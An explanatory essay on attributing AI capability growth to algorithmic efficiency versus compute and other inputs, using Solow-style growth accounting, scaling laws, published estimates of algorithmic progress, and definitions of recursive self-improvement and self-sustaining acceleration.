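# Separating algorithmic efficiency from input growth when measuring self-improving AI

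## What is being measured and why attribution matters

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train an AI model of a given ability. It has risen for years, while developers have also bought many more chips, hired more researchers and paid for better data. Working out how much progress came from better methods and how much from bigger inputs is an accounting problem that economists know well from studying factories and national economies. AI adds a complication because AI systems now do part of the research that produces the better methods.

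According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. Almost everything that goes into a model was changing at the same time. *Our latest work* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Both companies also spend billions on data, and Anthropic's researchers kept finding better ways to train models. Attribution means estimating how much of the eightfold gain came from each of these changes.

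Comparing an older model with a newer one cannot show what caused the improvement, because the inputs rose together. For example, a company that buys four times as many chips also hires people to use them. Economists subtract the growth due to measured inputs and attribute the rest to productivity (Solow's residual). Doing this for AI first requires units for the inputs and the output.

### Training compute, benchmarks and scaling laws

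A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer repeatedly runs text through the function, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In the second stage, called post-training, the developer uses worked examples and problems with checkable answers to make the model useful.

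Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all.

The output is harder to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In SWE-bench, the tasks are real bug reports from open-source software, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly full marks in two years, after which researchers could no longer use the benchmark to tell a good model from a better one. They therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The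 top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

A scaling law is an empirical relationship between input and output. When developers keep the method the same and add compute, performance improves along a smooth curve. The best-known example, the "Chinchilla" law of 2022, predicts a model's error on text from compute and data. For the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that works out at about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so equal gains in capability require multiplying compute by the same factor. Scaling laws matter for attribution because they let researchers estimate how good this year's model would have been with this year's chips and last year's methods, a combination nobody observed.

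### Growth in logarithms, and elasticities

When quantities multiply, it is easier to divide their combined growth using logarithms than percentages, because logarithms add. Suppose training compute grows 5× in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, so their product grows 15×. As percentages, the increases of 400% and 200% do not add up to the total increase of 1,400%. As natural logarithms, ln 5 (1.61) plus ln 3 (1.10) equals ln 15 (2.71). On this scale, compute accounted for 59% of the year's growth and efficiency for 41%.

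Both inputs are realistic: the 5× is Epoch AI's figure for compute, and 3× a year is a widely used estimate of efficiency gains in pre-training. But Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of 10× a year for efficiency when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10×, efficiency contributes more than compute, and across his interval its share runs from 30% to 71%. Any single percentage for how much of AI progress comes from algorithms therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is used.

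An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a laboratory's rate of discovery has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research effort, 1% more effort brings 0.5% more discovery, and the laboratory has to quadruple its effort to double its discoveries. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope. Its size depends on how the output is measured, which is a problem for capability because there is no agreed way to measure it.

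### Making models and making algorithms

Much confusion about AI progress comes from running together two activities that happen in the same building, often on the same chips. One makes a model:

C = C(A × T, D)

- C, on the left, is the capability of the finished model; on the right, C( ) is the function that turns inputs into capability.
- T is training compute, in FLOP.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls to a third, A has tripled.
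- D is data.

The product A × T is effective compute. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained it with round numbers in the company's video for prospective shareholders, which the programmer Willison (2026) transcribed. If a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of compute, a new method with a multiplier of 4 lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have taken 400.

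Two comparisons show the effect of A and D without an increase in T. Ho points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than its predecessor GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took about the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it put its limited compute into post-training, where returns were high. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2's error on text fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5× a year.

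A and D are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Ho thinks that most of what researchers have labelled algorithmic progress may be better data: cleaner text, synthetic examples aimed at the tasks that matter, and training on the outputs of larger models. An estimate without a separate measure of data quality attributes all of these improvements to A.

The other activity makes the methods themselves:

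rate of change of A = f(R, A)

Here R is research effort, a single index of researchers, experimental compute and AI labour, and f is the function that turns effort into improvements. Experimental compute is what a laboratory uses for trial runs rather than for the final training run of a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. AI labour is research done by AI agents, such as writing code or monitoring experiments.

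A also appears on the right-hand side because past discoveries affect later ones. They may supply tools that make further progress easier, or they may have used up the easy ideas. The economist Charles Jones built this structure into a model of innovation in 1995. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the second effect has dominated, so steady progress has required ever more researchers.

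Attribution is as hard here as it is for finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and that experiments per researcher were at a record high. OpenAI notes that this rise accompanied the spread of its coding agent, but that its available compute had also grown significantly. Both would raise the number of experiments, so we can't tell from the count alone how much each contributed.

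### Self-sustaining acceleration

Capability is the output of the first formula, and it enters R in the second through AI labour. Better algorithms make a more capable model, the model does more useful research, and the research yields better algorithms. Many technologies have feedback loops like this one. For example, engineers use computers to design computer chips.

The main question is whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Suppose a laboratory freezes its headcount and its stock of chips, and its algorithmic efficiency then doubles in twelve months. If the next two doublings take seventeen and twenty-four months, the loop is real but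 fizzling out. If they take ten and nine months, the acceleration is self-sustaining. The pattern depends on the elasticities around the loop, and a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that current systems are fizzling out, though the loop is getting stronger. Elasticities also change over time, so an acceleration can begin and then stall, for instance when AI agents have perfected the parts of training they are good at and the remaining parts limit progress.

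Suppose two developers each increase their effective compute 15× a year. The first multiplies its training compute by 5 and its algorithmic efficiency by 3, and achieves the efficiency gain by tripling its research staff and experimental compute. The second, a limiting case that no real company matches, keeps its staff and stock of chips constant and gets the full 15× from algorithms that its own models increasingly discover. Benchmarks would show identical progress. But if money or electricity runs short, the first developer immediately loses its growth in training compute and later loses much of its growth in efficiency, while the second keeps growing.

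A compute shortage is a serious possibility. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending quadrupled each year for three more years, it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year. Developers are pursuing both more compute and better algorithms. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, and its core business plan is to "close the loop" on AI research, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's share-sale prospectus.

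Bought progress can also be looped. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which buy more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is self-evidently running inside AI companies already. It is slower than a software loop because it requires building data centres, and it depends on investors' expectations because outside investment, more than revenue, currently pays for most of what the laboratories spend.

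### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term with no settled meaning. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and probably coined it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects about two dozen publications on the subject and finds that authors never reuse most of the terms they coin.

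A 2026 note from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, sorts current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) by strictness. Some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and others require full autonomy. Usage varies even in discussions of a single company, Anthropic. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to early signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was helping to speed up AI research. In June, Anthropic reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and said no such system existed yet. That same month, Jack Clark, a co-author of the stricter definition, used his newsletter to distinguish this "maximalist" RSI from a "prosaic" kind, a compounding speedup of the laboratories'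 productivity.

Research can be autonomous without accelerating, and the reverse, so the stricter definitions are not simply subsets of one another. A fully automated laboratory may still slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than its AI researchers improve, a possibility Good overlooked when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A laboratory where people still choose the research questions could accelerate if AI speeds up the rest of the work enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the onset of self-amplifying progress at the point where gains in research ability outweigh the rising difficulty of research, whatever the system's level of intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the improving unit as an arrangement of agents, people, automated tests and hardware, so it need not be one program rewriting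 its own code. Cunningham and colleagues dropped RSI as a technical term and instead use self-sustaining acceleration, which can be tested.

### Decisions that depend on the split

METR says attribution matters to it because of forecasting. A capability trend is only as reliable as the trends that drive it, and errors about A can lead to large forecasting errors. Ho cites Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, a prominent forecast of when AI would reach human level, whose original median was around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. The opposite mistake is to assume that a trend driven by fivefold annual growth in compute will continue after no one can pay for that growth.

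Limits on training compute raise the same problem because they cap T but not A. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a regulator caps training compute just below that. After three years, the capability will take only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency triples each year, or 10²³ if it grows tenfold each year. The regulator therefore needs to know the growth rate of A to estimate how long the cap will work. Developers also tend to move chips to other uses when a rule restricts one use. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 for security reasons, the compute it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. This example covers only one company over one week, but it fits what one would expect with such an expensive resource.

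Attribution also matters for setting safety thresholds on research that AI systems run themselves. OpenAI wants a legal requirement for AI companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI, and says it will slow or stop development of systems that it cannot adequately safeguard. Such a commitment needs a measurable trigger, and the pace of capability growth is a poor one. A company could cross the threshold by doubling its chip order while its agents contributed little, and a company with a stalled chip supply could stay below it while agents took over most of its research. Counting agent-workdays doesn't solve the problem, because it measures an input to R and the danger lies in how much faster A grows in response.

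## The productivity residual in economics and in AI

The Solow residual is the output growth that remains after subtracting the growth explained by measured inputs. Economists also call it growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Robert Solow gave the calculation its standard form in a 1957 paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, and applied it to the United States. AI researchers use the same subtraction to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but they have to find each input's weight in a different way.

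### Solow's derivation

A production function gives the output that a firm or an economy gets from its inputs. Solow's has two inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is hours of labour. A is productivity, a multiplier that raises output when the inputs stay the same. It has the same letter as algorithmic efficiency because it has the same role. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

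ln Y = ln A + ln F(K, L)

The rate of change of a variable's logarithm is its growth rate, so differentiating with respect to time gives

g_Y = g_A + ε_K × g_K + ε_L × g_L

where each g is a growth rate, ε_K is the elasticity of output with respect to capital and ε_L is the elasticity with respect to labour.

Statistical offices publish figures for output, capital and labour, but not for the elasticities. To observe one directly, somebody would have to give the economy 1% more capital, change nothing else and see what happened. Solow inferred the elasticities from what each input earns. A competitive firm keeps hiring until the last hour of work brings in just enough revenue to pay the wage, so the wage w equals the product's price p times the extra output from one more hour. Multiplying both sides by L and dividing by total revenue, pY, gives

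wL / pY = ε_L

The left side is labour's share of income, which national accounts do contain. The same steps give capital's share. Calling the shares s_K and s_L, and moving the inputs to the other side, gives the residual:

g_A = g_Y − s_K × g_K − s_L × g_L

Suppose output grows 3% in a year, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital earns 30% of income and labour the rest. Capital contributes 1.2 points and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points for productivity. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) explains that this method is appealing because prices give the slope of the production function at the points the economy actually passed through, so economists don't have to estimate the rest of the function. But the result is only as reliable as the assumption that each input is paid the value of its marginal product.

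### Why cost shares equal elasticities

Solow's method assumes that firms sell at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Hall (1989), in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, showed that economists can relax this assumption by using each input's share of costs instead of its share of revenue. The firm can then be a monopolist, as long as it takes the wage and the rental price of capital as given, produces at the lowest cost and has constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% more of every input yields 1% more output.

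Suppose a firm spends $70 on labour and $30 on capital. If the last dollar spent on labour produced more than the last dollar spent on capital, the firm could save money by shifting spending towards labour. So at the cheapest mix, an extra dollar adds the same output whether it is spent on labour or capital. One percent more labour costs 70 cents and 1% more capital costs 30 cents, so their effects on output are in the ratio 70 to 30. Under constant returns, the two effects add up to 1%, so the elasticities are 0.7 and 0.3, the same as the cost shares.

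In symbols, the firm minimises wL + rK, where r is the rental price of capital, subject to producing Y. With λ for marginal cost, the cheapest mix satisfies

w = λ × ∂Y/∂L and r = λ × ∂Y/∂K

Multiplying the first equation by L and the second by K gives

wL = λY × ε_L and rK = λY × ε_K

Total cost is the sum of these, so labour's share of cost is

wL / (wL + rK) = ε_L / (ε_L + ε_K)

Under constant returns, the denominator on the right equals 1, so the cost share equals the elasticity. Without constant returns, cost shares determine only the ratio between the elasticities. If the elasticities sum to 1.2, a 70% labour cost share corresponds to a labour elasticity of 0.84.

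Revenue shares are misleading when the firm has market power. Suppose the same firm charges 25% more than its costs. Its revenue is $125, and labour's share of revenue is 56%. An economist who uses that share and gives capital the remaining 44% will underestimate labour's contribution to output. If the firm then hires 10% more labour and adds no capital, output rises by about 7%, but the economist expects 5.6%. The economist would count the other 1.4 points as productivity growth, even though the firm has not become more efficient.

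Solow's original residual depends less on constant returns to scale than many critics have supposed. Hulten points out that deriving the residual from the production function doesn't require constant returns if economists measure capital's earnings independently. They need the assumption only when they infer those earnings, for example by assigning to capital all the income that labour doesn't receive.

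Solow also assumed neutral technical change. Because A multiplies the whole function, an invention raises the productivity of capital and labour in the same proportion, at any quantity of either. If inventions favour one input, the residual becomes a share-weighted average of the improvements to each, so a change in the shares can change the residual. The neutrality assumption often fails in AI training because some methods save a larger fraction of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

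### What economists found

Solow's data covered the private non-farm economy of the United States from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work rose from $0.623 to $1.275 at constant prices, and his index of A rose from 1 to 1.809. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives $0.705, the output per hour that the extra capital alone would have produced. Capital therefore explained about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, and Solow attributed the remaining seven-eighths to technical change. Technology's share is lower on a logarithmic scale, at 83%, because his dollar calculation counts all the extra output from combining more capital with better technology as technology's contribution.

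A year earlier, *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) had found a similar result over a longer period. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, output per person roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per person fell slightly and capital per person about tripled. With labour weighted at roughly three-quarters, total input per person rose only 14%, so productivity must have risen by about 250%. Abramovitz called this result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. Griliches recalled in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (1998) that the pioneers considered such a large residual an embarrassment.

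Economists soon began reading the residual as a measure of technology anyway. In a 1992 lecture, published the next year as *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, Abramovitz traced the habit partly to Solow's formal model, in which the residual is a shift in the production function. He thought it was a "grab-bag". Edward Denison spent more than twenty years separating out its contents. In crude accounting with his data, productivity accounts for 83% of the growth in output per hour for 1929–82. After he estimated the effects of education, workers leaving farms for better-paid jobs, and larger markets, 44% was left. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches went further in 1967 and argued that careful measurement should make the residual disappear. Their own measurements nearly eliminated it, but Denison then showed that part of the result came from an adjustment for how intensively firms used their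 machines.

Today's official accounts include many of these corrections. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) estimates that the American economy grew 2.33% a year between 1997 and 2024. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65, so the residual was 28% of growth. This isn't directly comparable with Solow's seven-eighths, which was a share of growth in output per hour, but inputs clearly account for much more growth than the early studies estimated.

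### What the residual contains besides technology

Any error in measuring inputs or output becomes an error in the residual. Singapore's national accounts, for example, show capital growing so fast that they imply almost no productivity growth. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) describes how Chang-Tai Hsieh repeated the calculation using wages and financial returns instead of input quantities and found productivity growth of 2.2% a year. The two methods must agree if the data are consistent, so the gap came from the data, and Hsieh argued that the official figures overstated the growth of capital. Estimates for China between 1978 and 2004 differ because of how output was measured. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares one estimate of productivity growth of 3.6% a year with another of about zero, which used a different series for real GDP.

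Investment in AI creates a similar problem. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, statisticians record a capital investment. If it spends the same amount on developing its own AI model and reorganising its work around the model, they treat much of the money as a running cost (Sytsma 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*). The resulting capital is missing from the accounts, so anything it later helps produce looks like productivity.

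Idle equipment has a similar effect over shorter periods. A factory that runs one shift in a recession and two in a boom has the same machines in both, so its measured productivity rises in the boom. In *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?*, Basu and Fernald (2000) report a correlation of about 0.8 between growth in US output and growth in the residual. They find that much of this correlation comes from changes in how intensively firms use their inputs and from workers and capital moving between firms. When a worker leaves a job that produces $30 an hour for one that produces $40, total output rises without any invention. Basu and Fernald object to calling this reallocation an error, because the economy does produce more from the same resources, but it is not a change in technology.

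Scale economies also end up in the residual. If all inputs grow 10% and output grows 12%, an accountant who assumes constant returns will report two points of productivity growth. Abramovitz suspected in 1956 that this had happened in the United States, where total capital had grown more than ninefold and a bigger market allowed more specialisation. Hall tested for scale economies using changes in demand unrelated to an industry's technology, such as a rise in military spending, which should not affect a true measure of technology. He found that the residual moved with demand in many American industries. Using cost shares instead of revenue shares would have removed this correlation if markups alone had caused it, but it made little difference, so Hall concluded that increasing returns were an important part of the explanation. Barro adds that one firm's investment can teach its competitors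 something. No firm is paid for that benefit, so capital's income share understates capital's effect, and the difference ends up in the residual.

### The same subtraction for AI training

Chess software is a clean example of the productivity residual in AI. Developers updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress by how much less computation a new version needed to play as well as an old one. Testers can compare the versions directly because the old ones still run.

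For AI training, the calculation starts with capability, C, expressed in an unusual unit: the training compute that the old method would have needed to reach it. With T for the training compute the developer actually used, algorithmic efficiency relative to the old method is

A = C / T

or, in logarithms,

ln A = ln C − ln T

This is Solow's subtraction with one input, whose weight is 1. The weight follows from the choice of unit rather than from data, since with the old method five times the compute produces, by definition, five times as much C. The difficult part is converting a test result into FLOP.

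Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP and this year's with 5 × 10²⁵. The new model is as capable as one trained with last year's method on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times last year's compute. The company used only 5 times last year's compute, so the residual is 30 / 5, or 6. On the logarithmic scale, ln 6 is 1.79 and ln 30 is 3.40, so efficiency accounts for 53% of the gain and compute for 47%.

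Nobody observed the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company wouldn't spend 30 times last year's budget on an outdated method just to complete its accounts. A researcher would instead see a higher benchmark score and use a scaling law to work out how much compute could have produced it. At the slope of about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 30-fold increase is worth about 22 points. If the researcher has the slope wrong, the same 22 points and the same 5-fold growth in compute give a different residual:

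| Assumed gain from 10× compute | Compute the old method would have needed | Residual | Efficiency's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 70× | 14× | 62% |
| 15 points | 30× | 6× | 53% |
| 18 points | 17× | 3.4× | 43% |

A 20% error in the slope can therefore more than double the estimate of A or nearly halve it. A smaller slope reduces the share of progress credited to compute and increases the share credited to algorithms.

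The AI residual also combines many different effects. Besides any unmeasured improvement in data, it includes compute that the FLOP count misses, such as compute used to generate synthetic examples. It also includes the effect of reallocating compute between stages of training. OpenAI's shift of compute to post-training for GPT-5 would have raised A even if neither stage had improved. If the researcher measures training time instead of operations, the residual includes utilisation too, because engineers who keep the same chips busier shorten a training run without reducing the number of operations it takes. And if a developer trains on material that closely resembles the benchmark, both the score and the residual rise.

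### Where the weights come from

Economists can use prices because firms reveal what an input is worth to them when they decide how much of it to buy. An AI company also buys its inputs at market prices, but cost shares don't work the same way here, because Hall's result requires constant returns, which in turn require an output with a natural unit. A shoe factory that doubles every input can count whether it makes twice as many shoes, but there is no equivalent test for whether a model is twice as capable. If a researcher replaced a capability score with its square, every elasticity would double while the company's spending stayed the same. Costs can at most show how important compute is relative to data.

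A market price would provide a unit for measuring output, but the capability produced by a single training run has no such price. The company trains the model for its own use, then sells access to it for months, together with computing capacity, customer support and a brand. Hulten describes the same obstacle, which Griliches identified in 1988, in accounting for research and development. A firm's research is an investment in itself, and the resulting knowledge has no observable price or separate income stream, so there is no income share with which to weight it.

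AI researchers therefore estimate the effect of compute in two main ways. One is a scaling-law experiment, in which they train a series of models with the same method and different amounts of compute, and fit a curve to the results. This lets them change one input and hold the others fixed, which economists can't do with a national economy. Because these experiments are expensive, researchers usually run them at small scale and extend the curve to the size of a frontier model. The estimate then depends on the curve keeping its shape over a range where they have few observations.

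The alternative is to fit a regression across models that developers have already released. This is much cheaper, and people outside the companies can do it. Barro's objections to regressions in growth accounting apply here almost unchanged. He warns that inputs tend to grow when technology improves, so a regression attributes some of technology's effect to them. In AI, the companies with the most compute may also have the best unpublished methods. If each tenfold increase in compute tends to come with methods worth an extra 3 points, a regression that omits those methods will estimate a slope of 18 when the true slope is 15. The residual in the example then falls from 6 to 3.4.

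Errors in the input data have the opposite effect. Barro notes that when economists measure capital badly, regressions often understate its contribution. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips, training time or model size. Random errors in these estimates flatten the fitted slope. If the slope falls from 15 to 12, the residual rises to 14. A regression can have both problems at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Barro also notes that a standard regression assumes constant weights, whereas income shares can change every year. For AI, a slope fitted to models from several years may not describe the method the researcher wants to use as a baseline.

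I would put more weight on a scaling experiment than on a regression when the experiment covers the relevant range of compute.

### Why a residual is not a causal claim

The 53% in the example describes how two measured changes combine to make a third. It is not an estimate of what would have happened without one of them. Similarly, BEA reports that nine of the eleven American industries that used AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024, but states that this does not imply that AI caused the improvement.

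Inputs and productivity are hard to separate because they affect each other. Abramovitz's 1992 lecture gives a historical example. Growth in capital per hour accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in American output per hour between 1855 and 1890, but less than a third between 1890 and 1927. Abramovitz thought technology still mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, because the new technology of the time needed so much physical equipment that businesses accumulated capital in order to use it. Growth accounting attributes the resulting growth to capital, even though new technology prompted the investment.

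Hulten shows how large this effect can be. Suppose output per worker grows 6% a year and capital earns a third of income. In steady growth, capital per worker also grows 6%, so the accounts attribute 2 points of growth to capital and 4 to productivity. But if people invest a fixed fraction of their income, capital per worker keeps growing only because better technology keeps raising that income. Without technical progress, growth in output per worker would eventually stop, so technology is responsible for all 6 points. When Hulten applied a correction of this kind to the United States for 1948–66, technology's estimated share of growth rose from 34% to 64%. The original residual correctly measured the shift in the production function, but it was a poor estimate of how much growth would have disappeared without that shift.

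In AI, compute growth also affects algorithmic progress. In the earlier example, a company's capability rose 30-fold in compute terms, with a factor of 5 from more chips and a factor of 6 from better algorithms. Based on the accounts, the company would have lost only the factor of 5 if its stock of chips had not grown. But its researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If the researchers had found only a 2-fold improvement with the old stock of chips, capability would have risen 2-fold instead of 30-fold. It would have been lower by a factor of 15, which is 80% of the logarithmic gain, although compute's share in the accounts is only 47%.

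The 2-fold figure is invented, and the real one is hard to find out because no company has gone through the same year both with and without compute growth. It also depends on why compute would have stopped growing, and the accounts for the actual year are the same whatever the reason. A legal cap on the size of training runs would leave the company free to buy more chips for experiments, so it might still find most of the 6-fold improvement. A shortage of electricity would restrict experiments as well as training.

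## Estimating algorithmic progress from published models

Outsiders can't rerun a year of AI development with the chips held constant, but they can list published models with each model's release date, test score and estimated training compute. Researchers use such lists to estimate the annual rate of algorithmic progress in two ways. They either pick a level of capability and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time, or fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. Both methods have given estimates of annual efficiency gains ranging from a few times to 10× or more.

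### The least compute that reaches a fixed level

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to train later neural networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier that had set a record in 2012. They re-implemented popular networks and trained them themselves, so they knew how much compute each one used. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7× a year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses this as its historical rate. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier language models can afford to retrain them, so later researchers have relied on estimates of the compute the developers used.

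In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he took the models that scored at least that high, kept only those trained with less compute than every earlier one, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. At 30 points, for example, five models released between December 2024 and September 2025 set successive records for lowest compute, and the fitted line shows compute falling 17-fold a year.

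The median threshold gives 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×. He chose the weights himself, to favour thresholds with many record-setting models. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That implies training efficiency improved by about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute spent on each answer offsets part of the saving in training.

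Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used bands of capability instead of thresholds. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In the ten bands with enough record-setting models, the compute required fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered these figures unreliable and used them only to check a regression.

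### Scaling laws with a time term

Regressions of this kind also began with image models. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model to revisit Hernandez and Brown's question. They found that the compute requirement halved about every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. The change of method alone raised the annual estimate by half.

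For language models, the standard reference is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known errors on three standard collections of text, and fitted

L = (c₁ / N^α) × e^(−at) + (c₂ / D^β) × e^(−bt)

- L is the model's error in predicting text.
- N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training data.
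- t is the date, in years from a reference year.
- α and β are scaling exponents, which set how fast the error falls as N and D grow.
- a and b set how fast the error falls with the date alone, when N and D stay the same.
- c₁ and c₂ are constants.

A year of progress reduces the data part of the error as much as multiplying D by e^(b/β) would, so the time terms convert into efficiency gains. The fitted values were b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so a year was equivalent to a 0.90 log-point increase in data. For parameters, a = 0.004 and α = 0.068, which gives another 0.06. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the gains sum to 0.96 log points a year, or 2.6×. Resampling the data gave a central estimate of 2.7× (required compute halves every 8.4 months), with a 95% interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. People usually quote the estimate as 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6×,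 citing a 2024 study.

Neither a nor b on its own differs significantly from zero. When the estimate of one is high, the estimate of the other is low, and only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The result also depends on the choice of equation. Ho and Besiroglu's team tried about 90, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the interval ran from 1.6× to 256× a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reports that a later recalculation with updated data widened the interval for the main estimate to 1.5–64×.

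The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* regression replaces error on text with the capability score C:

C = k × ln T + b

In this model, k is the gain in capability from more training compute, T, and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the developer uses the same method at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. They used this average to calculate b for every model and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The annual gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

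The estimate of k differs across the three families. Llama 2 has a slope of 0.20, which implies 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which implies 20×. Including statistical error widens the range to 1–50×. Ho's team could not explain the low slope of Llama 3.1.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a possible reason. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same text, so the extra compute in the larger models went only into parameters. A developer that also increased the data would have gained more from the same compute, and the slope would have been steeper.

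Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their equation is Solow's subtraction with an estimated weight:

g_A = g_H / ε − g_T

g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_T that of training compute, and ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute. They estimated ε at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.19 log points a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the required growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it supplies 1.39, and the remaining 1.23 is algorithmic progress of 3.4× a year. Their own figure, from the growth rates in METR's data, is 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×.

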